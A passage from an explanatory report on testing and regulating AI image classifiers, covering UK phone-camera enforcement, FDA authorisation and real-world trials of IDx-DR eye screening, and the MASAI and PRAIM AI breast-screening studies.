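Type approval doesn't appear to apply to these phone and seatbelt cameras. The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and lane enforcement camera handbook* (2023) covers equipment for enforcing speed limits, traffic lights and prohibited lanes, but not phone or seatbelt laws. Proof of an offence seems to depend instead on the photograph and the people who examine it. In a contested case, B P Collins expect the argument to be partly about whether the image clearly shows a handheld device and whether the reviewers followed their procedure.

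Treating the two kinds of camera differently is sensible because a magistrate can judge from a photograph whether a driver is holding a phone, but not whether a car was doing 68 or 74 mph.

The Home Office is reviewing type approval, but the review isn't aimed at this difference. According to its *Call for evidence summary*, the Home Office wants a system that "fosters innovation and delivers robust assurance", and the review covers the equipment already in the handbook. Manufacturers mostly want faster decisions. Their trade body, ITS UK, told Highways Magazine that approvals were running three to five years late. In *Roads* (Jones, 2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, a Home Office minister promised only that the review would finish "as soon as practicable" and offered no proposals.

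### Should a classifier have to pass the same test?

Applying the speed test to image classifiers unchanged would be a mistake. The classifier in the first section's worked example, with 99% specificity, could be useful with human review, but it would have only a 0.7% chance of classifying 500 harmless images without a false flag. A supplier could also pass the test by raising the threshold until the software flagged almost nobody, because the international limit sets no penalty for misses.

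The results would also depend heavily on the choice of images. A laboratory can check a speed camera against a known speed, but there is no equivalent standard for photographs of drivers. A mediocre classifier might do well on 500 randomly chosen photographs, because nearly all the drivers would have an empty hand on the wheel. A good classifier would probably fail if the photographs were all of people holding wallets to their ears.

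Having a person check every image isn't a good reason to skip testing altogether. The police were also supposed to check the speed cameras' evidence, but they couldn't see the wrong speed limit.

Human review probably doesn't make AI cameras as reliable as the speed cameras that the Home Office has just rejected. In Victoria, reviewers discard about 140 flags for every 6 fines. If all of those discarded flags were harmless, reviewers could wrongly approve only about one harmless flag in 53,000 to match the English cameras' rate of one error in 2,260. Even the optimistic estimate for Victoria's two-person rule, one wrong fine in about 400, is more than five times the English rate, so nobody could use AI cameras if ministers held them to Madders' standard.

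I would test the whole process, not just the software. The Home Office could have volunteers drive past a camera holding phones, wallets and vapes, or wearing black belts over black shirts, and add the photographs to the reviewers' normal queue without telling them. It could then set a maximum share of harmless flags that reviewers may approve. If they approve none of $n$ harmless flags, we can be 95% confident that their true error rate is below roughly $3/n$. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 photographs. Showing a rate below one in 53,000 would take about 160,000, which is probably impractical, so the standard would have to tolerate more errors than the speed cameras made.

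Staged photographs would also avoid the need to delete pictures of innocent drivers, as Victoria has to, because the volunteers could agree to let the government keep them. The same photographs could then be used to test each new version of the software. Repeated testing matters because an upgrade introduced the English fault, and a supplier may want to retrain a classifier far more often than once every three to five years.

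## Eye screening for diabetes without a doctor's reading

In all the traffic systems described so far, a person is supposed to look at the image before anyone pays a fine. IDx-DR, a medical system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018, does not require that step. It checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease, and a family doctor can act on the result without an eye specialist seeing them.

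As in cancer screening, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because it can leave a disease that causes blindness untreated for a year or more. The software may also be unable to read a photograph, which has turned out to be very common in ordinary clinics.

### The disease and the photograph

Diabetes raises blood sugar, which damages the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) describes three stages of this damage, called diabetic retinopathy. At first, tiny bulges form in the vessels and may leak a little blood, usually without affecting sight. Then the damage and bleeding spread. Finally, the eye grows fragile new vessels, which can bleed and detach the retina. Fluid can also build up in the macula, the central part of the retina,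 and blur vision, a condition called macular oedema. In 2017 about a third of people with diabetes in the UK had some retinopathy, and 12% had a form that threatened their sight.

People with diabetes need regular eye checks because treatment works best before they notice anything wrong. In the United States, fewer than half of them keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx-DR is meant for the primary care offices that these patients already visit.

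The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. One algorithm checks the focus and exposure, and whether the right part of the retina is in view. If the photographs fail this check, there is no result. If they pass, separate detectors search for signs of damage such as bulging vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result for the patient. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, either the software has detected "more than mild" retinopathy and the doctor should refer the patient to an eye care professional, or the result is negative and the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

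The threshold is "more than mild" because American guidelines recommend only yearly follow-up for people with no retinopathy or a mild form. For anything more severe, a specialist should consider treatment.

### The trial in ten primary care offices

The trial ran from January to July 2017 at ten primary care sites and enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Ordinary staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. If three attempts produced no usable set of photographs, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times.

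The reference standard used much better pictures than the software had. Certified photographers took stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and they scanned the macula with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which measures retinal thickness. Three readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's results, and the majority decided. This made the test demanding, because the software could be marked wrong for missing disease outside its own photographs. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory study, where experts graded the same pictures that the software analysed.

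IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, and several of the researchers worked for the company or had ties to it. To guard against interference, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the company from seeing the results until the data were final.

| Software's result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
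| Total | 198 | 621 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The main published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. The specificity is adjusted because the trial recruited some patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases.

Most of the 25 missed patients had less severe disease. The software flagged all 16 people with the final, proliferative stage, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a sight-threatening form. It did somewhat worse on macular oedema seen on the OCT scan, catching 16 of 19 cases.

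### Where the targets came from

Abràmoff and colleagues had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which they say reflected how many patients they expected to enrol and what the regulator required. They treat sensitivity as the safety criterion and link specificity to needless referrals, but they don't derive either target from how much worse a missed case is than a needless referral.

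To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The higher target figures were the performance the planners assumed when calculating how many patients they needed. If the true sensitivity was 85%, a trial with 149 diseased patients would have at least an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity below 75%. With the 198 diseased patients actually analysed, an observed sensitivity of only about 81 or 82% would have been enough to pass this test.

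The trial did not establish that IDx-DR catches more than 85% of cases, which was the target. The estimate was 87.2%, but its 95% confidence interval (81.8% to 91.2%) includes values below 85%. The specificity result is stronger because its whole interval (88.3% to 92.7%) lies above the 82.5% target.

A 75% floor for sensitivity seems reasonable even for a system that no doctor checks. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. The comparison is rough because those studies had different patients. But many of the people IDx-DR is meant for would otherwise get no examination, so even 75% would be a large improvement.

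### Patients without a result

The sensitivity and specificity exclude 33 patients whose photographs the software still rejected after all retakes. Abràmoff and colleagues report a separate success rate of 96.1%, meaning that the software gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients the reading centre had graded.

Ten of the 33 patients had more than mild disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the sensitivity to 83% (173 of 208). Counting all 33 as referrals would give a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. The second method seems fairer, because the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), tells clinics to retest such patients immediately or send them to an eye care provider. A clinic that sent them home instead would miss a larger share of cases than the trial did.

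Another 40 patients had no grade from the reading centre. As a worst case, the researchers assumed the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still high enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75% or lower.

### Referrals and misses per 1,000 patients

Deliberate recruitment made the share of diseased patients in the trial higher than a clinic should expect. Among patients enrolled in the ordinary way, 97 of 500 (19%) had more than mild disease. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients if 20% or 5% had it, using the trial's headline accuracy and assuming that 4% have unusable photographs and go to a specialist.

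| Per 1,000 patients screened | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the disease | 167 | 42 |
| Flagged, without it | 71 | 85 |
| Referred for lack of a usable photograph | 40 | 40 |
| **Total referred** | **278** | **167** |
| Sent home with the disease | 25 | 6 |
| Sent home without it | 697 | 827 |

In the first clinic, 70% of flagged patients have the disease, as does about one in 29 of those sent home. In the second, a third of flagged patients have the disease, as does one in 139 of those sent home.

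The FDA was not very worried about needless referrals. People with diabetes are supposed to have an eye examination every year, so a false alarm mostly sends them to an appointment they should have had anyway. This is a good argument for a low referral threshold, but no similar argument applies to traffic fines.

The agency argued less convincingly that later screenings could catch missed cases because retinopathy progresses slowly. In a separate test of repeatability, operators photographed each of 24 people ten times, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. If the software misses a case this year and the eye doesn't change, it will probably miss it again next year. Rescreening helps mainly because the disease gets worse, and the software is better at detecting severe disease.

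### No fixed number in the FDA's rules

IDx applied through the De Novo route, which is for types of device with no equivalent on the market. The FDA granted the request in three months. The decision created a new category, the "retinal diagnostic software device", and put it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Devices in this category must meet special controls. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) formally added these controls to the agency's regulations.

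Section 886.1100 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations lists the controls. The manufacturer must measure sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals, and test how much the results vary between users and cameras. It must also provide training in taking good photographs and show that the training works. The label must report the device's performance and warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis, so patients need to be told that follow-up care is critical.

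None of these controls sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity. The FDA judges each device on its own evidence. IDx discussed the targets for its trial with the agency beforehand, but they did not become a rule for later products. In Britain, by contrast, every one of 500 readings from a speed camera must fall within a published limit.

A single required score would be hard to set for eye screening because, as with phone cameras, the score depends heavily on the test. Nearly the same software scored 97% in the laboratory and 87% in primary care. The drawback of judging each device individually is that a clinic can't infer from FDA authorisation alone what share of cases a device catches, so it has to read the label.

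IDx-DR is authorised only for adults who have diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with photographs from one camera, the Topcon NW400. It doesn't screen for glaucoma or other eye diseases. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and 6 of them received a negative result. These results weren't errors by the trial's definition, but a patient who hears "negative" could easily take it to mean that their eyes are healthy.

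Later products can use a shorter route, called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Eyenuk's EyeArt received clearance this way in August 2020 (Innolitics, 2020). AEYE Health's system followed in November 2022, with almost the same restrictions as IDx-DR, including the same camera (Innolitics, 2022).

The special controls also require each manufacturer to have a protocol that defines how large a technical change to the software must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under IDx's protocol, the company needs a new 510(k) before it can sell a version with a change that large. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, went through this process for version 2.3, as FDA's *510(k) Summary* (2022) describes. The manufacturer first judges whether a change is large enough, so the protocol's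 reliability depends on the quality of the testing behind that judgement. This is still more control than Victoria's justice department had when it couldn't be certain which software version its traffic cameras were running.

### Google's software in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists when Google began testing its retinal software there in 2018. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the result could take ten weeks. Google's software could in principle produce a result within ten minutes, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

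*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is based on visits to 11 clinics and interviews with the nurses who used the eye-screening software. The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. It had learned from high-quality images, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections also delayed screening. At one clinic, staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

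Google changed the procedure during the study so that specialists reviewed the rejected photographs together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). In effect, the clinics brought back a human reader for the images that the software couldn't handle.

A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), measured accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software gave its result immediately, and a retina specialist later read every image as a safety measure. For vision-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and their specificities were almost identical. A safety check by people who miss more cases than the software is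 useful only if either can trigger a referral, and it may do harm if the specialist can overrule the software's flags.

In 2025 Google announced plans to support about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years with a local company, Perceptra (Wang, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*).

### Rejecting too many photographs, or too few

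Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest poor photographs are still the main practical problem. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff couldn't get a picture for 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. Only 63.4% of patients got a result, compared with 96.1% in the American trial.

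The difference comes largely from the rules for retakes. The German staff used no eye drops and couldn't try again once the software had rejected a set. In the American trial, 64.7% of patients had a usable set on the first try, almost the same as the German figure. Later attempts, often with drops, raised that to 96.1%. A clinic that skips the drops to save time would probably get a result closer to the German one, especially with older patients, whose photographs were harder to use. Practice also matters. One student's rejection rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

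Among the German patients who got a result, the software rated the disease more severe than the ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. The 41.0% is not a rate of needless referrals, because a patient with healthy eyes wouldn't be sent to a specialist for a rating of "mild" disease.

Google's software also rejects many photographs in southern India, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had American ophthalmologists regrade a random sample of 4,537 images, including ones that the software had cleared. Traffic agencies rarely publish this kind of audit. The software rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the software rejected nearly a third. It referred all 146 patients with severe or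 proliferative disease, though with no misses in 146 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. The sample also left out images on which the three graders couldn't agree, which were probably the hardest ones.

Rejecting too few photographs is more dangerous than rejecting too many. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested a Danish product, RetinaLyze, in ten general practices. The software accepted every photograph, although experts considered 18.6% of them too poor to grade. It caught 14 of 19 eyes with any retinopathy, a sensitivity of 73.7%, and only 31.1% of the eyes it flagged had the disease. Leaving out the poor photographs raised the sensitivity to 80%. These figures are very uncertain because so few eyes were diseased, but the increase is plausible, since blur can hide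 small lesions and make a diseased eye look healthy.

At a public health centre in India, AI screening software rejected 4 eyes as ungradable, while human graders rejected 50, according to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. The software detected 78.9% of the cases that needed referral but only 26.5% of those with macular oedema.

A stricter image quality check raises the measured sensitivity but sends more people to specialists unnecessarily. Two products can't be compared fairly on sensitivity alone if one gives no result for a fifth of patients.

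### Britain's plan to check one negative in ten

England invites people with diabetes for eye screening every one or two years, and trained people grade the photographs. A second person checks those graded abnormal and a random 10% of those graded normal. In 2024 the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, received a proposal to replace the first grader with software. No one would then look at about 90% of the photographs that the software cleared. Scotland already uses an older program in this way.

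In England the software is compared with trained human graders because it would replace them, whereas in the United States it is often used for patients who would otherwise not be examined. On 202,886 screenings from north-east London, only three of eight commercial products matched the graders' sensitivity for disease that needs referral, and all three had lower specificity, according to the UK National Screening Committee's evidence review. IDx-DR was not among the eight, but in two other studies it also matched human sensitivity with lower specificity.

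The review recommends trying the better products in the working service, with human graders still reading whatever the software flags. It also suggests checking more than 10% of the negatives at first. In the worked example where 20% of patients have disease, a 10% check would find only two or three of the 25 missed patients per 1,000 screened, but over a few hundred thousand patients it would measure the miss rate precisely. The committee opened a consultation in May 2026 and for now does not recommend automated grading (UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026)).

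### Whether patients reach the specialist

A referral helps only if the patient goes to the appointment. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues combined six studies in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026). They found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after screening with AI as under the usual arrangements, but the confidence interval is wide (1.18 to 3.03) and they rate the evidence as low-certainty.

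Some of the studies compare groups that aren't comparable. In ACCESS, an American randomised trial in young people with diabetes, 16 of 25 patients (64%) with an abnormal result from IDx-DR saw a specialist, compared with 18 of 83 (22%) in the control group, who all had a routine referral and no sign that anything was wrong. People who have just heard that they may have an eye disease have a much better reason to go. A clearer result is that every patient in the AI group completed an eye examination, because it took place during the diabetes visit, while 22% of the control group did (*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*).

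A randomised trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of faster results on whether patients attended a referral. Software read everyone's photographs, and patients who needed a referral were told either immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Attendance was 51.5% among those told immediately and 39.6% among those told later. The gain is modest, and presumably any method that gives an immediate result could produce it, including a specialist reading the photographs over a video link.

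In a Thai study of Google's software, 89.1% of referred patients attended after automatic text reminders, but 58.3% of the photographs were ungradable.

Missed appointments can leave more patients without a specialist's examination than the software's errors do. In the worked example, the software correctly flags 167 patients and misses 25. If only 51.5% of the 167 attend, as in Rwanda, another 81 patients with the disease go unexamined. Raising attendance to 64% would bring in about 21 of them, nearly as many as the 25 a perfect classifier would add to the referral list. The British review found no study that measured whether any of this prevents loss of sight.

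### Liability and payment

A patient can blame a doctor who reads a photograph and misses the disease. With IDx-DR, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, which calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional". The FDA's special controls don't mention liability, so another manufacturer could meet all of them and leave the liability with the clinic.

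The promise makes sense for the error that only the software can make, because a family doctor with no training in reading retinas can't be expected to notice a missed haemorrhage. The promise also gives the manufacturer a financial reason to avoid misses, a reason BusPatrol lacked in Miami-Dade.

The FDA's conditions still call for physicians to review the results and advise patients about referrals. A doctor who ignores a positive result, sends a patient home without getting a usable photograph or uses the wrong camera has made a separate mistake, and a manufacturer would have good grounds to argue that its promise doesn't cover that mistake.

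American clinics can bill for the software's reading under its own procedure code, 92229. Without the code, a clinic would have to cover the cost of a test in which no professional interprets the image. Clinics have rarely used it. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million American patients that recorded only 3,440 uses between 2019 and 2023, across all the FDA-authorised products. Even if just 5% of those patients had diabetes, that is about one screening for every 1,500 patients with diabetes over five years. The database may miss screenings that clinics never billed for, and the manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but the low count suggests that the software is not widely used.

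## Breast screening with AI as one of the readers

IDx-DR can give a patient the all-clear without a doctor seeing the photographs. The largest studies of AI in breast screening have tested using the software to save some of a second doctor's work, with at least one doctor still reading every mammogram.

### One reader or two

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray pictures, two of each breast. One radiologist examines them in single reading and two in double reading, where a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. If the mammogram still looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy.

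Adding a second reader considerably increases the share of cancers detected. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 Danish mammograms, sensitivity was 63.7% for the first reader alone and 73.9% for both readers with arbitration, at almost the same specificity.

Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. Many grow between rounds, but about 20–30% show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so their rate is a good measure of what a screening programme misses.

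### The software that came before

Double reading was never common in the United States, because most practices couldn't afford a second radiologist. In the late 1990s the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. Insurers paid extra for it, and it spread quickly.

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published the first large test in 2007. They followed 222,135 women at 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002, during which seven of the clinics adopted CAD. Specificity at those seven then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, NEJM Clinician reports. That is 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, and the cancer detection rate didn't change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN.

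Another study found that CAD helped single readers catch more cancers with only a small rise in recalls (AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*). But a larger American study of digital mammograms by Lehman and colleagues in 2015 found no improvement in accuracy. Fenton complained in Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* that clinics had adopted the software before anyone was certain of its benefits.

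When the software marks a cancer, the mark helps only if the radiologist had overlooked the cancer and then changes their mind, and a mark on healthy tissue does harm only if the radiologist believes it. Testing the software alone could not have shown whether either happens, so a study has to compare what radiologists decide with and without it. The more recent European studies do this.

### How MASAI divided the work

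The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The women had their mammograms at four sites in south-west Sweden, and radiologists at one hospital in Malmö read them all (Lång et al.).

A commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the mammogram without them. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% or so, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to process a mammogram, which happened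 for 0.8% of the women in the interim analysis, the mammogram got standard double reading.

(Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.)

The researchers showed radiologists the score to bias them deliberately. They hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and that a high one would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. But a wrong score can mislead a radiologist. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the bias did no harm. The unchanged rate is good evidence that radiologists weren't accepting bad flags, but it can't show whether low scores led them to overlook cancers. The rate of interval cancers is a better test of that.

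In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the AI group's detection rate had to be above 3 cancers per 1,000 women, a low threshold given the usual rate of about 5. The actual rate was 6.1. Radiologists carried out 46,345 readings in the AI group, including those at consensus meetings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. At 50 mammograms an hour, the difference is about 740 hours of work.

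### What "non-inferior" allowed

The retinal trial in the previous section had to rule out a sensitivity below a fixed floor of 75%. MASAI instead compared the new arrangement with the old one. Its main measure was a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{interval cancer rate with AI}}{\text{interval cancer rate without AI}}$$

The AI arrangement would count as non-inferior if the trial could rule out an $R$ above 1.2, meaning over 20% more interval cancers. This 20% is the non-inferiority margin. Finding no significant difference would be much weaker evidence of non-inferiority, because a very small trial would almost always produce that result.

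Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20% margin by considering interval cancers together with workload, but they don't give a calculation. In the control group, 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, so a 20% increase would add about 0.35 per 1,000. The AI arrangement saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women. With a 20% increase, the clinic would therefore be accepting one more interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, or 52 hours of a radiologist's time. That seems hard to justify unless the radiologist would spend those hours on something very valuable. But the margin is a worst case, and an arrangement that was really 20% worse would have had very little chance of passing.

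*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
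| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

$R$ was 0.88, so the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers. The trial therefore showed non-inferiority, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers (p = 0.41).

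The result passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By a rough calculation, two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past 1.2. The best estimate would still have favoured AI, so it matters little which side of 1.2 the upper end fell on.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Gommers and colleagues counted 38 that were larger than 2 cm or more advanced, compared with 48 in the control group. They present this comparison as descriptive only.

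### Where the extra sensitivity came from

The sensitivity result is statistically significant, but sensitivity can rise even if just as many women have an interval cancer after screening. In MASAI, sensitivity was the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it. If the AI group had had the same interval cancer rate as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

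Most of the gain did come about this way. The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, so about 1.2 extra diagnoses per 1,000 women need explaining. Some are presumably cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway, and finding them early may help. Others could be overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, which exposes her to treatment and its side effects without any benefit.

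In situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, are the main concern because some of them never would. In the interim analysis, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers and the control group had 38, a difference that accounts for 22 of the 41 additional cancers. The older CAD software had shown a similar pattern. The clinics in Fenton's study found 34% more in situ cancers after adopting it, with no matching rise in invasive cancers, though the increase could have been due to chance.

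The full MASAI data are more encouraging. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel points out that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That makes overdiagnosis less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some small invasive cancers grow very slowly. The next screening rounds will be more informative, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if the software mostly found them early.

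MASAI used one make of mammography machine, one AI product and 16 radiologists at one hospital, most of them very experienced. The trial can't show that a less experienced radiologist reading alone would do as well.

### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

The German study PRAIM is over four times as large and much more varied, with 461,818 women, 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared mammograms read with and without Vara, a commercial AI system. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes it.

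Two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups. Vara tagged more than half of the mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram unsuspicious. The counts make it possible to follow what CAD studies could only infer:

- The software found 3,959 mammograms in the AI group suspicious enough for an alert.
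- Radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 of them, mostly because they had already marked the others as suspicious.
- They changed their assessment in 1,077 cases.
- The clinics recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer.

More than a third of the recalls that followed an accepted alert found a cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the study. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected involved a cancer.

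The comparison with the control group is less reliable because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four pictures at once. As a result, more of the women with cancer ended up in the control group. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

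They dealt with the problem by weighting. For each mammogram, they estimated the probability that someone would use the AI viewer, given which radiologists were reading and whether the software had tagged it as normal. Mammograms with a probability near one half counted most, and those that almost always or almost never went to the AI viewer counted little. The correction changes the results a great deal:

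| | AI, unadjusted | No AI, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the raw figures, the AI group has more recalls and a smaller share of them find cancer, but both differences reverse after weighting. The adjusted figures are surely closer to the truth, since the raw ones mix radiologists with different habits. But the weighting can only correct for the tag and the readers. If radiologists also switched viewers when an untagged mammogram looked difficult, the AI group would still contain too many easy cases. That would make its recall rate look too low and understate how many cancers AI helps to find.

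PRAIM easily met its 10% non-inferiority margin for both detection and recall, with 17.6% more cancers found (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and 2.5% fewer recalls (6.5% fewer to 1.7% more). A placebo check, which should have shown no effect if the adjustment worked, gave 0.8%, though with an interval of roughly 10 points in either direction.

Ductal carcinoma in situ, the most common in situ type, accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. The 7.8% increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The AI group also had 29% fewer high-grade invasive cancers, the fastest-growing kind. AI can't have prevented these cancers, because they were already there when the women had their mammograms. The most likely explanation is chance, since the study made many such comparisons and this one was only just significant, but it's also possible that some bias remained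 or that radiologists using AI missed some of these cancers. The interval cancers should help to settle this, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to report them after two to three years of follow-up.

### Who is allowed to read

In the United States, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. The physician must be licensed, have specific training in mammography, and read at least 960 examinations every two years to stay qualified. Every radiologist in MASAI read more than that, and 12 of the 16 read at least 5,000 a year. CAD never conflicted with the act because a physician still read every mammogram. Software that cleared mammograms without a physician reading them would conflict with it, regardless of the software's accuracy or FDA device classification.

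European guidelines recommend double reading, according to Lång and colleagues, but Germany's screening programme requires it. Under a binding national guideline, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference follows if either finds it suspicious. This requirement may be one reason why PRAIM kept both readers in the AI group and could only estimate how much work the software might save.

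The European results may not carry over to countries that use single reading. A European programme can remove one of its two readers and still have a radiologist read each mammogram, but a typical American clinic has only one reader to begin with. Clinics like these therefore can't expect MASAI's 44% reduction in reading workload. AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's single-reading programme, is more relevant to them. According to the review of the field, radiologists there found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. Modern software may have succeeded where CAD failed, although AI-STREAM wasn't randomised.

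### Britain's trial of 660,000 women

NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports that Britain's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) recruited its first women in Cambridge on 23 November 2026. The planned date in the trial register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), was nearly seven months earlier. About 29 more centres are due to join. The trial has some urgency because more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, according to the Royal College of Radiologists in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*.

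Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three arrangements:

1. Two people read each mammogram without AI.
2. One person reads it, and the software replaces the second reader.
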